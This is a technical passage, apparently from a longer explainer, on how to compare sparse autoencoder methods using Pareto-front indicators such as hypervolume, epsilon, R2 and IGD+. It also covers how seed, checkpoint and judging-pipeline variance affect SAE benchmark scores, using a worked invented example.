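The reference error matters less in this example. Raising it from 0.40 to 1.0, the error of an SAE that explains nothing, adds the same area to both methods because both start at L0 = 20. The scores become 144.0 for A and 144.4 for B. B still leads by 0.4, but that lead falls from 1.1% to 0.3% of the total, so a claim like "5% more hypervolume" means little without the reference point. Lowering the reference error can reverse the ranking. At (200, 0.25), neither method's sparsest SAE counts, and A wins by 10.5 to 10.0.

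The scale of the axis matters too. Researchers often plot L0 on a logarithmic axis, on which going from 20 to 40 active latents is as big a step as going from 100 to 200. With base-2 logarithms and a reference L0 of 300, the three strips are 1.32, 1 and 1.58 wide. A scores

$$1.32 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.18 + 1.58 \times 0.24 = 0.693,$$

and B scores 0.726.

| Reference point | L0 axis | A | B | Ahead |
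|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 0.40) | Linear | 36.0 | 36.4 | B |
| (300, 0.40) | Linear | 60.0 | 59.4 | A |
| (200, 0.25) | Linear | 10.5 | 10.0 | A |
| (300, 0.40) | Base-2 logarithm | 0.693 | 0.726 | B |

Taking logarithms keeps L0 values in the same order, so it can't change which SAE dominates which, but it does change how much each strip counts. The last strip makes up 80% of A's hypervolume on the linear axis and 55% on the logarithmic one, and the L0 at which A overtakes B moves from 240 to 3,125. A change of units doesn't affect the comparison, because it scales both totals equally. Measuring error in percentage points, for example, would multiply both by 100.

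### Advice on the reference point

Frequent users of hypervolume have not agreed on a reference point either. The common guideline is to place it slightly beyond the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each metric found on the best available frontier. In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues found that different papers had used the nadir point itself and points 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% beyond it for the same test problem.

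They recommend a value that depends on the number of results. First rescale each metric so that its best value on the frontier is 0 and its worst is 1. Then, for two metrics and $\mu$ results per method, set both coordinates of the reference point to

$$r = 1 + \frac{1}{\mu - 1}.$$

Three evenly spaced results on a straight frontier lie at (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). With the reference point at $(r, r)$, removing the middle result loses an area of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Removing an end result loses $0.5 \times (r - 1)$, which is also 0.25 at $r = 1.5$, but only 0.05 at $r = 1.1$ and nothing at $r = 1$. A reference point that is too close therefore gives the ends of the frontier little or no weight, while one that is too far away gives them more weight than everything between them.

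In the invented comparison, the best available frontier consists of B's SAEs at L0 of 20 and 50 and A's SAE at L0 of 100, so L0 ranges from 20 to 100 and error from 0.16 to 0.27. With $r = 1.5$, the reference point is (140, 0.325), and B has the larger hypervolume, 13.6 to A's 12.6.

This is a sensible default, and a laboratory can adopt it before seeing the results. But SAE curves aren't straight, and their points aren't evenly spaced. At this reference point, removing A's SAEs one at a time would lose 0.75, 4.0 and 2.4, which are far from equal. If a laboratory knows it would never use an SAE with more than, say, 150 active latents, that limit is a better basis for choosing the reference point than any formula.

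It also helps to publish enough for readers to redo the calculation. *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the reference point for every problem and a second point that is better than every result, then divides each hypervolume by the volume of the box between the two points. In the running example, with (0, 0) as the second point, A covers 45.0% of the box and B covers 45.5% when the reference L0 is 200. When it is 300, A covers 50.0% and B covers 49.5%.

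### One extra SAE

Suppose the laboratory trains the extra SAE for method A imagined earlier, at (35, 0.26). The new point lies on the line between its neighbours, so it doesn't show that the method has improved, but it fills in a corner of the staircase. Between L0 values of 35 and 50, A's error is now 0.26 instead of 0.30, which adds $15 \times 0.04 = 0.6$ to its hypervolume. With the reference point at (200, 0.40), A's total rises from 36.0 to 36.6, above B's 36.4.

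An obvious precaution is to train both methods at the same L0 values, but the ranking can still depend on which values are chosen. If B also had an SAE at 35, on its own line at 0.24, B would score 36.85 and lead again. If each method then had another SAE at 75, again on its line, both would score 37.35. If the laboratory could fill in the lines completely, A would win by 38.7 to 38.3.

This happens because a staircase holds each error constant until the next SAE. B's lead of 0.03 at L0 = 20 therefore counts in full up to L0 = 50, although the interpolated lines are only 0.01 apart by then. B won at this reference point because each method's three SAEs were far apart in L0. Comparing the areas above interpolated curves avoids this problem, but it assumes that SAEs between the tested ones would have fallen near the lines.

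### What a larger hypervolume proves

Hypervolume is popular despite the many ways to change the winner, mainly because it never contradicts dominance. If one set of SAEs weakly dominates another, but not the reverse, the first set has the larger hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues call this property strict monotonicity, and other authors call it Pareto compliance.

To prove this, suppose B is better than A. Then B covers all the space that A covers. B also has some SAE, $b$, that no SAE of A weakly dominates, so every SAE of A is worse than $b$ on at least one metric. This stays true for points slightly worse than $b$, so there is a small box beside $b$ that B covers and A doesn't. B's total is therefore strictly larger.

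The argument holds only if $b$ is strictly better than the reference point on every metric. Otherwise the extra box lies outside the measured region or has no area. With the reference point at (200, 0.25), for example, a method could improve its sparsest SAE from 0.30 to 0.26 on the second metric without increasing its hypervolume.

A larger hypervolume doesn't prove that a method is better. From B's 36.4 and A's 36.0 we can conclude only that A is not better than B. A better method wins at every suitable reference point and on every increasing scale, so a single reversal proves that neither method is better. Here A wins at a reference L0 of 300 and B wins at 200, so the two methods are incomparable.

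If B won or tied at every possible reference point, it would weakly dominate A. But B loses when the reference point is just beyond A's least sparse SAE, at (110, 0.165). A scores $10 \times 0.005 = 0.05$ there, and B scores zero because none of its SAEs has an error below 0.165. Whenever one method has an SAE that the other fails to match, the first method will win at a reference point close enough to that SAE.

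Zitzler and colleagues discuss a two-sided version of hypervolume. Instead of one total for each method, it gives the area that only B covers and the area that only A covers. With the reference point at (200, 0.40), these are 1.4 and 1.0. Their difference is the same 0.4 as the difference between the totals, but the two areas also show that each method covers a larger area that the other doesn't. If B were better than A, and all the SAEs were inside the reference point, A's exclusive area would be zero. Anyone who reports hypervolume for SAEs should probably report it in this form.

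### Why no finite list of scores is enough

Adding a few other scores to hypervolume, such as one for how evenly a method's SAEs are spaced, would not solve the problem. The theorem of Zitzler and colleagues mentioned earlier applies to any finite list of scores that are each calculated from one set at a time.

Their proof compares two sizes of infinity. On the plot of error against L0, any two points on a downward-sloping line are incomparable, because the one further right has a higher L0 and a lower error. So every set of points from the line is a valid frontier.

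Suppose two different collections, $P$ and $Q$, have the same list of scores. Some point $z$ is in one and not the other. Say it is in $P$, and that $P$ has other points as well. Then $P$ is better than $\{z\}$, since it contains $z$ and more. $Q$ is not better than $\{z\}$, because every point in $Q$ is incomparable with $z$. But a rule that uses only the scores must give the same answer for $P$ and $Q$, so one of its answers is wrong. (Collections with a single point need a slightly different argument.) Different collections must therefore have different scores.

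There are more collections than possible lists of scores. By Cantor's theorem, a line has more subsets than points, but a finite list of real numbers, however long, has only as many possible values as a line has points. Two different collections must therefore share a list, which contradicts the previous step.

Comparing three SAEs per method doesn't require a rule that works for infinite collections. Zitzler and colleagues do find an exception for sets of limited size, but it is no use in practice. It interleaves the digits of all the scores into one long decimal, from which a computer could recover the original table and check dominance. A larger decimal doesn't mean a better method, so the number only stores the table in another form.

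They also show that if one SAE must weakly dominate another exactly when it is at least as good on every score, we need at least as many scores as there are metrics. For example, with two metrics, B's SAE at (20, 0.27) and A's at (50, 0.22) are incomparable, but a single score always ranks them or ties them. That result has to come from a preference that dominance doesn't contain.

### Epsilon, R2 and IGD+

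The theorem doesn't apply to indicators computed from two sets together, such as the additive epsilon indicator, which gave 0.01 for B and 0.03 for A. The multiplicative form of this indicator is the factor by which a method's scores would have to shrink for it to weakly dominate the other method. B's factor is $0.17/0.16 = 1.06$ and A's is $0.30/0.27 = 1.11$. Both are above 1, so neither method weakly dominates the other. Because this form uses ratios, researchers can combine L0 and error without first putting them on the same scale.

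Epsilon needs no reference point, and adding the SAE at (35, 0.26), which changed the hypervolume result, leaves all four of these numbers unchanged. Zitzler and colleagues recommend epsilon for general claims. But it takes more numbers than hypervolume. Comparing the seven architectures in SAEBench, for example, would take 42 values instead of seven.

The R2 indicator takes a different approach by averaging over imaginary users. Each user puts a weight $w$ on L0 and $1 - w$ on error, and judges an SAE by its larger weighted distance from an ideal point. With the ideal point at zero and $x$ and $y$ as the rescaled L0 and error, the user's score for an SAE is $\max(wx, (1-w)y)$. Each user chooses the SAE with the lowest score, and R2 is the average of these lowest scores over all weights:

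$$R2(S) = \int_0^1 \min_{(x,y) \in S} \max\big(wx,\ (1-w)y\big)\,dw.$$

Suppose we divide L0 by 100 and error by 0.30, the largest values in the example. A user with $w = 0.5$ would choose the middle SAE from either method, scoring 0.367 with A and 0.350 with B, where lower is better. Averaged over all users, however, A is slightly better, with 0.339 against 0.341 for B. If we divide L0 by 50 instead, it counts twice as much, and B is better, with 0.414 against 0.420 for A. R2 therefore replaces the choice of reference point with a choice of scale.

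Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, point out that an ideal point is often easier to find than a worst one. For SAEs, a natural ideal point is zero error and zero active latents. They also show that the integral above is strictly monotonic, at least for two metrics, and give a fast way to calculate it exactly. This contradicts the common belief that only indicators based on hypervolume are strictly monotonic, which Guerreiro and colleagues stated in 2020. Zhao and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, still describe hypervolume as the only indicator of its kind with this property.

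Most software replaces the integral with an average over a fixed list of weights, which loses part of the guarantee. A better method still never scores worse, but it may only tie. With 11 weights, for example, at most 11 SAEs can affect the score, and a new SAE that isn't the best at any of those weights adds nothing to it. In one test, about 1,000 weights seemed to approximate the exact value well enough.

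IGD+, or inverted generational distance plus, measures how far a method falls short of a list of target points $Z$:

$$\text{IGD}^{+}(S) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z}\ \min_{p \in S} \sqrt{\sum_i \max(p_i - z_i,\, 0)^2}.$$

The maximum with zero means that IGD+ counts only shortfalls. The older IGD uses ordinary distance, so it can penalise an SAE for beating the target. If the target is (50, 0.22), an SAE at (50, 0.17) is further away than one at (50, 0.21), although the first SAE is better. IGD+ gives both a distance of zero.

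The targets should ideally come from the best possible frontier, which nobody knows for SAEs. A common substitute, used in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), is to merge the results of all the methods being compared and keep those that no other result dominates. In the example, that leaves (20, 0.27) and (50, 0.21) from B and (100, 0.16) from A. A falls short of these targets by 0.03, 0.01 and 0, an average of 0.013. B falls short only on the last target, by 0.01, for an average of 0.003.

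So B wins clearly on IGD+, but the result depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose the laboratory adds a method C, whose SAEs all have L0 values above 100 and errors below 0.16. Each of these SAEs becomes a new target, and B falls short of each by 0.01 more than A does. Four such SAEs are enough to put A ahead of B, although neither A nor B has changed.

| Indicator | What the researcher has to choose | If one method is better than the other | Result for A and B |
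|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Reference point, linear or logarithmic axes | It always scores better | Depends on the reference point |
| Epsilon, multiplicative | Nothing | The two factors identify it | Incomparable |
| R2, exact | Ideal point, scale of each metric | It always scores better, for two metrics | Depends on the scale |
| R2, listed weights | The same, and the weights | It never scores worse | Depends on the scale and weights |
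| IGD+ | Target points, scale of each metric | It never scores worse | B, with the merged targets |

When two curves cross, the epsilon indicator is the safest of these measures because it doesn't force a ranking. The others rank one curve above the other, and the researcher's choices largely determine which one ranks higher.

### More than two metrics

Hypervolume takes only a sort and a few multiplications to calculate with two metrics, but it becomes hard to calculate with many. The textbook method adds the volumes of all the boxes, subtracts the overlaps of every pair, adds back the overlaps of every three, and so on, which takes about a million terms for 20 SAEs. Much faster algorithms exist, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that the general problem is #P-hard, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to stay fast as the number of metrics grows. Sampling random points and counting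 how many a method dominates gives a good estimate. Computing time probably won't be the main obstacle for a benchmark with a few dozen SAEs and eight metrics.

A more serious problem is that the number becomes difficult to interpret. The volume of an SAE's box is the product of its margins over the reference point, so one small margin can cancel several large ones. Suppose we rescale eight metrics so that a margin of 1 is perfect. An SAE with a margin of 0.5 on all eight has a volume of $0.5^8 = 0.0039$. One with 0.9 on seven metrics and 0.005 on the last has a volume of 0.0024, so it ranks lower despite being far better on seven of the eight. Some researchers might want such a harsh penalty for one bad score, but few would guess that hypervolume imposes it. Including the same measurement twice under different names also squares its margin.

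The reference point also becomes more influential. Ishibuchi and colleagues calculated how much each of 1,001 evenly spaced results contributed to the hypervolume of a frontier with five metrics. A specialist on this frontier is the best on one metric and the worst on the other four. The box that only it covers is 0.1 long on its good metric and $r - 1$ long on each of the others. With $r = 1.1$, the box's volume is $0.1 \times 0.1^4$, the same as for every other result. With $r = 1.5$, it is $0.1 \times 0.5^4$, 625 times as large, while the contributions of results in the interior of the frontier don't change. At that setting, a method could get a high hypervolume from a handful of extreme SAEs that nobody would use.

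Non-dominated SAEs become more common as metrics are added, and each one adds a little hypervolume. A new SAE may therefore increase a benchmark's total hypervolume across eight metrics only because it has an unusual combination of mediocre scores.

For SAEs, it seems better to compute hypervolume over only two metrics that the researcher has a reason to trade against each other, and to report the other metrics separately.

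### What dictionary-learning papers report

A few searches in December 2026 found no dictionary-learning paper that reports a hypervolume. That is too few searches to rule out such a paper, but the practice appears to be rare. SAE papers usually plot the curves and describe how they look.

That is enough when the curves are far apart. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on vectors that summarise places on the Earth's surface, and reports that all three SAE variants reconstruct better than every baseline at every L0, so hypervolume would only confirm the ranking. At an L0 of 16, the SAEs leave 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for a baseline whose dictionary stays fixed during training. Changing the training seed moves explained variance by less than one percentage point.

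*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) is a case where hypervolume could mislead. It introduces HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to work at many sparsity levels. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE matches or beats TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128, across all sparsity levels in the plot. A researcher calculating hypervolume could score HierarchicalTopK at dozens of values of $k$ with almost no extra compute, while TopK would have only three points. HierarchicalTopK would then get a larger area even if its error were identical to TopK's at all three. Using only the three shared values of $k$ would remove this advantage, but it would also hide a real benefit of the method, that one training run covers all of them.

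The closest thing to a whole-frontier number for SAEs is a suggestion in a LessWrong post, *how to better report sparse autoencoder performance*. It complains that the usual plot becomes messy with five or six nearby curves and gives no convenient value for the size of a Pareto improvement. Its remedy is to fit a Hill curve, an S-shaped curve with a few parameters. One simple version for explained variance is

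$$\text{explained variance} = \frac{L_0^{\,n}}{K^n + L_0^{\,n}},$$

where $K$ is the L0 at which the SAE would explain half the variance and $n$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Fitting this to the invented scores, using a straight-line fit to the log odds of explained variance, gives $K = 3.8$ and $n = 0.50$ for A, and $K = 1.3$ and $n = 0.37$ for B. B needs fewer latents to explain half the variance, but A improves faster as latents are added, and the fitted curves cross at an L0 of about 65. The fit uses all the SAEs and needs no reference point, and an extra SAE on the curve would hardly change it. However, both values of $K$ are far below the lowest L0 that the laboratory tested, so a headline that B "needs only a third as many latents" would be an extrapolation to SAEs that nobody has trained.

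Hypervolume is more common elsewhere in machine learning, where it has brought the same difficulties. *APEX* (2026), which trains a generative model for several goals at once, uses a different reference setting for each of three purposes and acknowledges that the choice affects how to interpret the result. One of its comparisons scores only the final version of each model, so each hypervolume is just a product of margins over the reference point and doesn't describe a trade-off curve. One of the reference points, taken from early in training, has four coordinates, including 0.81 on a metric where higher is better. If a single version of each model were scored against that point, a model with 0.83 on this metric would have twice the hypervolume of a model with 0.82 that matched it on everything else.

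## How much scores change from run to run

Changing one error value by 0.01 reversed the hypervolume ranking of methods A and B. Such a ranking deserves less weight the more the scores would change if the laboratory repeated the work. Repeating the work can mean changing any of four things.

- The training seed is the random number that sets an SAE's initial weights and the order of its training data. A new one produces a different SAE from the same recipe.
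- The evaluation seed sets the random choices in scoring a finished SAE, such as which texts, probes or latents the metric uses.
- The checkpoint is the saved copy of the SAE that researchers score. Scores keep moving during training, so the choice of copy matters.
- The judging pipeline is everything around a language-model judge, including the model, the prompt, the text corpus and the examples it sees.

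These sources don't average out in the same way. If a laboratory trains $T$ SAEs with a method and scores each of them $E$ times, the variance of the method's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{T E},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ are the standard deviations due to the two kinds of seed. Suppose they are 0.010 and 0.004. One SAE scored once gives an average with a standard deviation of 0.0108. Scoring that SAE five times only lowers it to 0.0102, because all five scores share the same training run. Training five SAEs and scoring each once lowers it to 0.0048.

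Papers differ in what they vary between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds, each of which set the initial weights, training samples and evaluation samples. This is some evidence that the total variation is small, but two runs give only a very rough estimate of it and can't show how much each source contributes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, so their results don't include variation from data order.

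### Scoring one SAE five times

To isolate evaluation noise, Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation with five evaluation seeds on the same SAE, a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He turned off activation caching so that the runs wouldn't share data. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between an evaluation's five scores was noise.

The standard deviation ranged from 0.1% of the average score, for sae-probes with two latents, to 39%, for TPP with ten latents zeroed. These percentages exaggerate the difference between metrics because they depend on how far the average score is from zero. TPP with ten latents zeroed and sparse probing with one latent have nearly the same standard deviation (0.010 and 0.009), but their average scores are 0.025 and 0.722, so the standard deviations are 39% and 1.2% of the average.

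It is more useful to compare the noise with the range of scores that SAEs get. The shuffled-decoder experiment described earlier included a real SAE and one with random weights, and Chanin scored each with three evaluation seeds, using smaller evaluations. The real SAE's standard deviation, as a share of the gap between the two SAEs' scores, was about 1% for RAVEL, 4% for sparse probing with five latents, 10% for autointerp, 12% for SCR and 66% for TPP. TPP is still by far the noisiest. Autointerp looks nearly as noisy as SCR by this measure, although its relative spread in the five-seed experiment was only 0.5%.

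Some of the autointerp noise comes from choosing 1,000 latents at random. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation on the 65,000-latent SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002. On three other public SAEs it barely changed, so reusing the same latents takes little extra work but may not help much.

### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose two SAEs are equally good on some metric and a researcher scores each once. Each score has variance $\sigma^2$, so the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2$. If we knew $\sigma$, we could say that chance produces a difference larger than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time.

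In practice we have an estimate, $s$, from five runs. With so few runs, the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the value for four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs). The smallest reliable difference between two single scores is then

$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s = 3.93\,s.$$

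If the researcher scores each SAE $S$ times and compares the averages, Chanin's formula is

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

With three evaluations of each SAE, the formula gives a threshold of $2.776 \times 0.816\,s = 2.27s$, and with five it gives $2.306 \times 0.632\,s = 1.46s$. The paper's text gives roughly $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula. Using 1.96, as if $\sigma$ were known, would give the first number, but the second is too low even then. A researcher who used the paper's numbers would wrongly find a difference between equally good SAEs about 12% of the time with three evaluations and 15% with five, instead of 5%.

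| Metric | Standard deviation, $s$ | One evaluation each | Three each | Five each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
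| TPP, 10 latents | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

The last three columns show the smallest reliable difference. For TPP with ten latents and one evaluation, this difference is larger than the SAE's average score of 0.025. Another SAE would have to score about 0.064, more than two and a half times as much, for the difference to be reliable.

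These thresholds apply to one SAE. Chanin says the standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two across the four public SAEs he tested, and he recommends recalculating it when the threshold matters. His tables show larger gaps. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small, so a threshold calculated on one SAE could be far too strict or far too lenient for another.

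The formula also assumes that the two SAEs get independent evaluation seeds. If a laboratory scores both with the same seeds, and therefore on the same texts, some of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels in the difference. If the two scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Sharing seeds takes no extra work and usually makes sense.

### Training the SAE again

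Even a perfect evaluation would only show which of two trained SAEs is better. A claim about methods has to hold for other SAEs trained the same way. Chanin's thresholds are too low for comparing methods because they leave out the variance between training runs.

A separate experiment in the same paper includes this variance. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier with three seeds. The variants differed only in how many smaller group sizes they drew at random at each training step, from one to four, which is the kind of small change researchers often want to test. All 12 SAEs had 32,768 latents and an average L0 of 100, and were trained on 300 million tokens. Chanin scored nine checkpoints of each SAE, excluding the early part of training, giving $4 \times 3 \times 9 = 108$ scores per metric.

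He then split the variance of the scores into three parts:

- $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance of the four variants' overall averages.
- $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between the averages of the three training runs of a variant, averaged over the variants.
- $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between the nine checkpoints of a run, averaged over the runs.

If a metric can distinguish the variants, a large share of its variance should come from differences between them. Chanin set the threshold at 0.20 because the share exceeded that less than once in 1,000 trials of simulated pure noise. Seven of the 34 metrics exceeded the threshold: sae-probes with one and with five latents, RAVEL, and the four that Chanin counts as reconstruction metrics. One of those four is the share of latents that are alive, which measures how much of the dictionary is in use. Only the other three measure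 reconstruction, namely squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity (how well the reconstruction's direction matches the activation's).

On nine metrics, the best variant was different for each of the three training seeds. These metrics included sparse probing with one latent, and SCR and TPP with ten latents. If a researcher had trained each variant only once and compared them on one of these metrics, the winner would have depended on the seed.

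Nine of the 34 metrics had a different winner for each of the three seeds, which is fewer than chance would produce. If each winner were drawn at random from the four variants, all three would differ with probability $\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 37.5\%$, or for about 13 metrics. All three would match for about two metrics, but in the experiment they matched for nine. As a group, the metrics therefore carry some information about the variants, though many of them overlap and the counts aren't independent. Chanin also treats the changing winners as an illustration rather than as separate evidence.

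The checkpoint share was the largest of the three for most metrics. Part of it comes from real improvement in the SAE's reconstruction during training, and part is random variation. Both are reasons to compare SAEs at the same point in training. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint also biases the comparison. If nine checkpoints differ only by chance, the best of them will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a new method scored at its best checkpoint has an advantage over a baseline scored at its last.

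### Testing the 0.20 bar

The simulation behind the bar treated all 108 scores as independent, but the nine checkpoints of a training run share its initial weights, and lucky initial weights can raise all nine scores. For comparing variants, there are only 12 independent results, three for each variant.

We can test the variants at that level with an F ratio. If all four variants were equally good, their averages would still differ, because each is an average over only three training seeds. The variance of those averages would be about $V_{\text{seed}}/3$. Dividing the observed variance by this expected amount gives

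$$F = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}/3} = 3 \times \frac{\text{variant share}}{\text{seed share}}.$$

Chance alone would give an F-statistic near 1. With four variants and eight within-variant degrees of freedom, chance would produce a value above 4.07 only 5% of the time.

| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | Over 200 |
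| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 9.0 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

RAVEL and sae-probes with five latents have the same variant share, 0.25, but only sae-probes passes. If the variants were equally good, the variation in RAVEL's scores between training seeds would still produce an F of 2.9 or more about one time in ten. RAVEL's rankings of the variants also agreed poorly between seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for sae-probes with five latents. The experiment doesn't establish that RAVEL can detect differences of this size, but it may still be able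 to, since a test with three seeds per variant misses many real effects.

SCR with 20 latents shows the problem with the original bar more clearly. Its variant share of 0.15 is in the range Chanin calls weak evidence, because pure noise rarely produced a share that high in the simulation. But its seed share is 0.68, so differences between training seeds alone would be expected to produce a variant share of about $0.68/3 = 0.23$, which is higher than the observed share.

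Some metrics do better on the stricter test. KL divergence, which measures how much the SAE's reconstruction changes the language model's next-token probabilities, did not meet the original criterion because its scores varied so much between checkpoints. Its scores hardly varied between seeds, and its F of 9.0 passes easily. TPP also passes with 2 or 500 latents zeroed. Passing shows only that TPP ranks the variants consistently, and with 500 latents zeroed it ranks SAEs lower the longer they train.

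Autointerp is a borderline case. The paper doesn't specify whether its variances were calculated by dividing by the number of values or by one fewer. If the divisor was the number of values, the factor of 3 in the formula becomes 2.67 and autointerp's F drops to 3.9, just below the critical value. None of the other results in the table would change.

The shares also suggest roughly how much Chanin's thresholds should grow for comparisons between methods. For sparse probing with one latent, the seed variance is three times the checkpoint variance. If the checkpoint variance includes most of the evaluation noise, the difference between two separately trained SAEs has about twice the standard deviation that evaluation noise alone would give, so the threshold of 0.035 would become about 0.07. For sae-probes with five latents, the same calculation raises the threshold by only 7%.

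Repeating training runs is practical at this scale. Each of Chanin's 12 SAEs took about three hours to train on one H100. Scoring an SAE on the full set of metrics takes between one and a half and three hours, plus the cost of the autointerp judge. A lab with the budget to evaluate one SAE five times can therefore usually do two or three training runs instead, and would learn more from them for most metrics. Longer runs are harder to repeat. Chanin trained another set of SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens, at about 12 hours each, and used only one seed because more would have been too expensive.

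In the running example, suppose the laboratory trains A and B three times at each L0 and the unexplained variance has a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. The smallest reliable difference between the averages is then $2.27 \times 0.004 = 0.009$. B's lead of 0.03 at L0 = 20 is well above this, and the differences of 0.01 at 50 and 100 are barely above it. With a standard deviation of 0.005, those two differences would be too small to be reliable.

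### How the judging pipeline moves autointerp scores

Rerunning an autointerp evaluation with a new seed doesn't vary the judge, the prompt or the corpus, which usually differ between papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter by changing one part of the pipeline at a time, for SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The tests used four text corpora, two language models to write the descriptions and three rewordings of each description. They also repeated the choice of examples shown to the describing model five times, each time drawing a random 10 of a latent's 100 strongest examples.

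The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability as the share of the variance in latents' scores that comes from lasting differences between the latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and about 0 if a latent's old score doesn't help predict its new one. The table gives the results for detection, in which a judge decides which texts activate the latent. This score is the most similar to SAEBench's.

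| What changed | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Share of variance, Pythia | Share of variance, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 20% | 17% |
| Model writing the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 8% | 13% |
| SAE architecture | | | 1% | 15% |

The variance shares leave out the differences between latents, so they compare only the five sources with each other. Architecture accounts for little of the variation, so the paper's main conclusion is that pipeline choices matter more. Some of the corpus effect may be legitimate, because a latent for computer code has little to respond to in an encyclopedia. The effect of the draw is harder to justify, because the choice of ten examples out of 100 shouldn't change how interpretable a latent is.

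One latent on Pythia got almost the same description in all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations and variable assignments". Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Its simulation score, which is the correlation between the judge's predicted activations and the real ones, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The scores therefore need to be checked even when the descriptions stay the same.

These results are for individual latents, but comparisons of methods use averages over hundreds of them. A single latent's detection score is based on about 20 texts, so it changes in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between latents in the draw experiment was also about 0.05, so an ICC near zero is not surprising. Averages vary much less. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, and Chanin's averages over 1,000 latents had a standard deviation of 0.004.

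Changing the corpus shifted average scores about as much as changing the architecture did. On Pythia, the average detection scores for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs were 0.657, 0.678 and 0.658, a range of 0.021, while the BatchTopK average varied by 0.033 across corpora. A paper that scored Matryoshka on one corpus and copied BatchTopK's score from a paper that used another could rank the two wrongly just because the corpora differed. The ranking can also change with the choice of score, as Matryoshka had the best average of the three on detection and the worst on simulation.

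van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but for simulation this isn't true of the draws. The Pythia averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, while the three architectures differed by only 0.15. Random sampling can't explain such large shifts, because with about 240 latents it should move the average by only 0.02 or so. The averages on Apertus were also nearly the same, draw by draw: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something that each numbered draw had in common on both models, such as its random seed or the order of the texts, probably caused most of the change. The low ICC for simulation may therefore reveal a flaw in one pipeline more than a general weakness of the score.

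In the architecture comparison on Apertus, the ReLU SAE had an L0 of about 4,000, or 6% of its 65,536 latents, while the other two SAEs had an L0 of about 160. Yet the average detection score was 0.618 for the ReLU SAE and 0.619 for the Matryoshka SAE. Such a small difference could mean that the architectures are equally interpretable, but it seems just as likely that the score doesn't distinguish a sparse dictionary from one that is hardly sparse.

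Researchers should score every method in a comparison with the same pipeline, and compare autointerp scores across papers only if the pipelines match. The paper recommends reporting the corpus, the method of selecting examples, the number of draws, the exact model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. Repeating the evaluation with new draws is the way to measure stability that takes the least effort.

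### Similar scores from different latents

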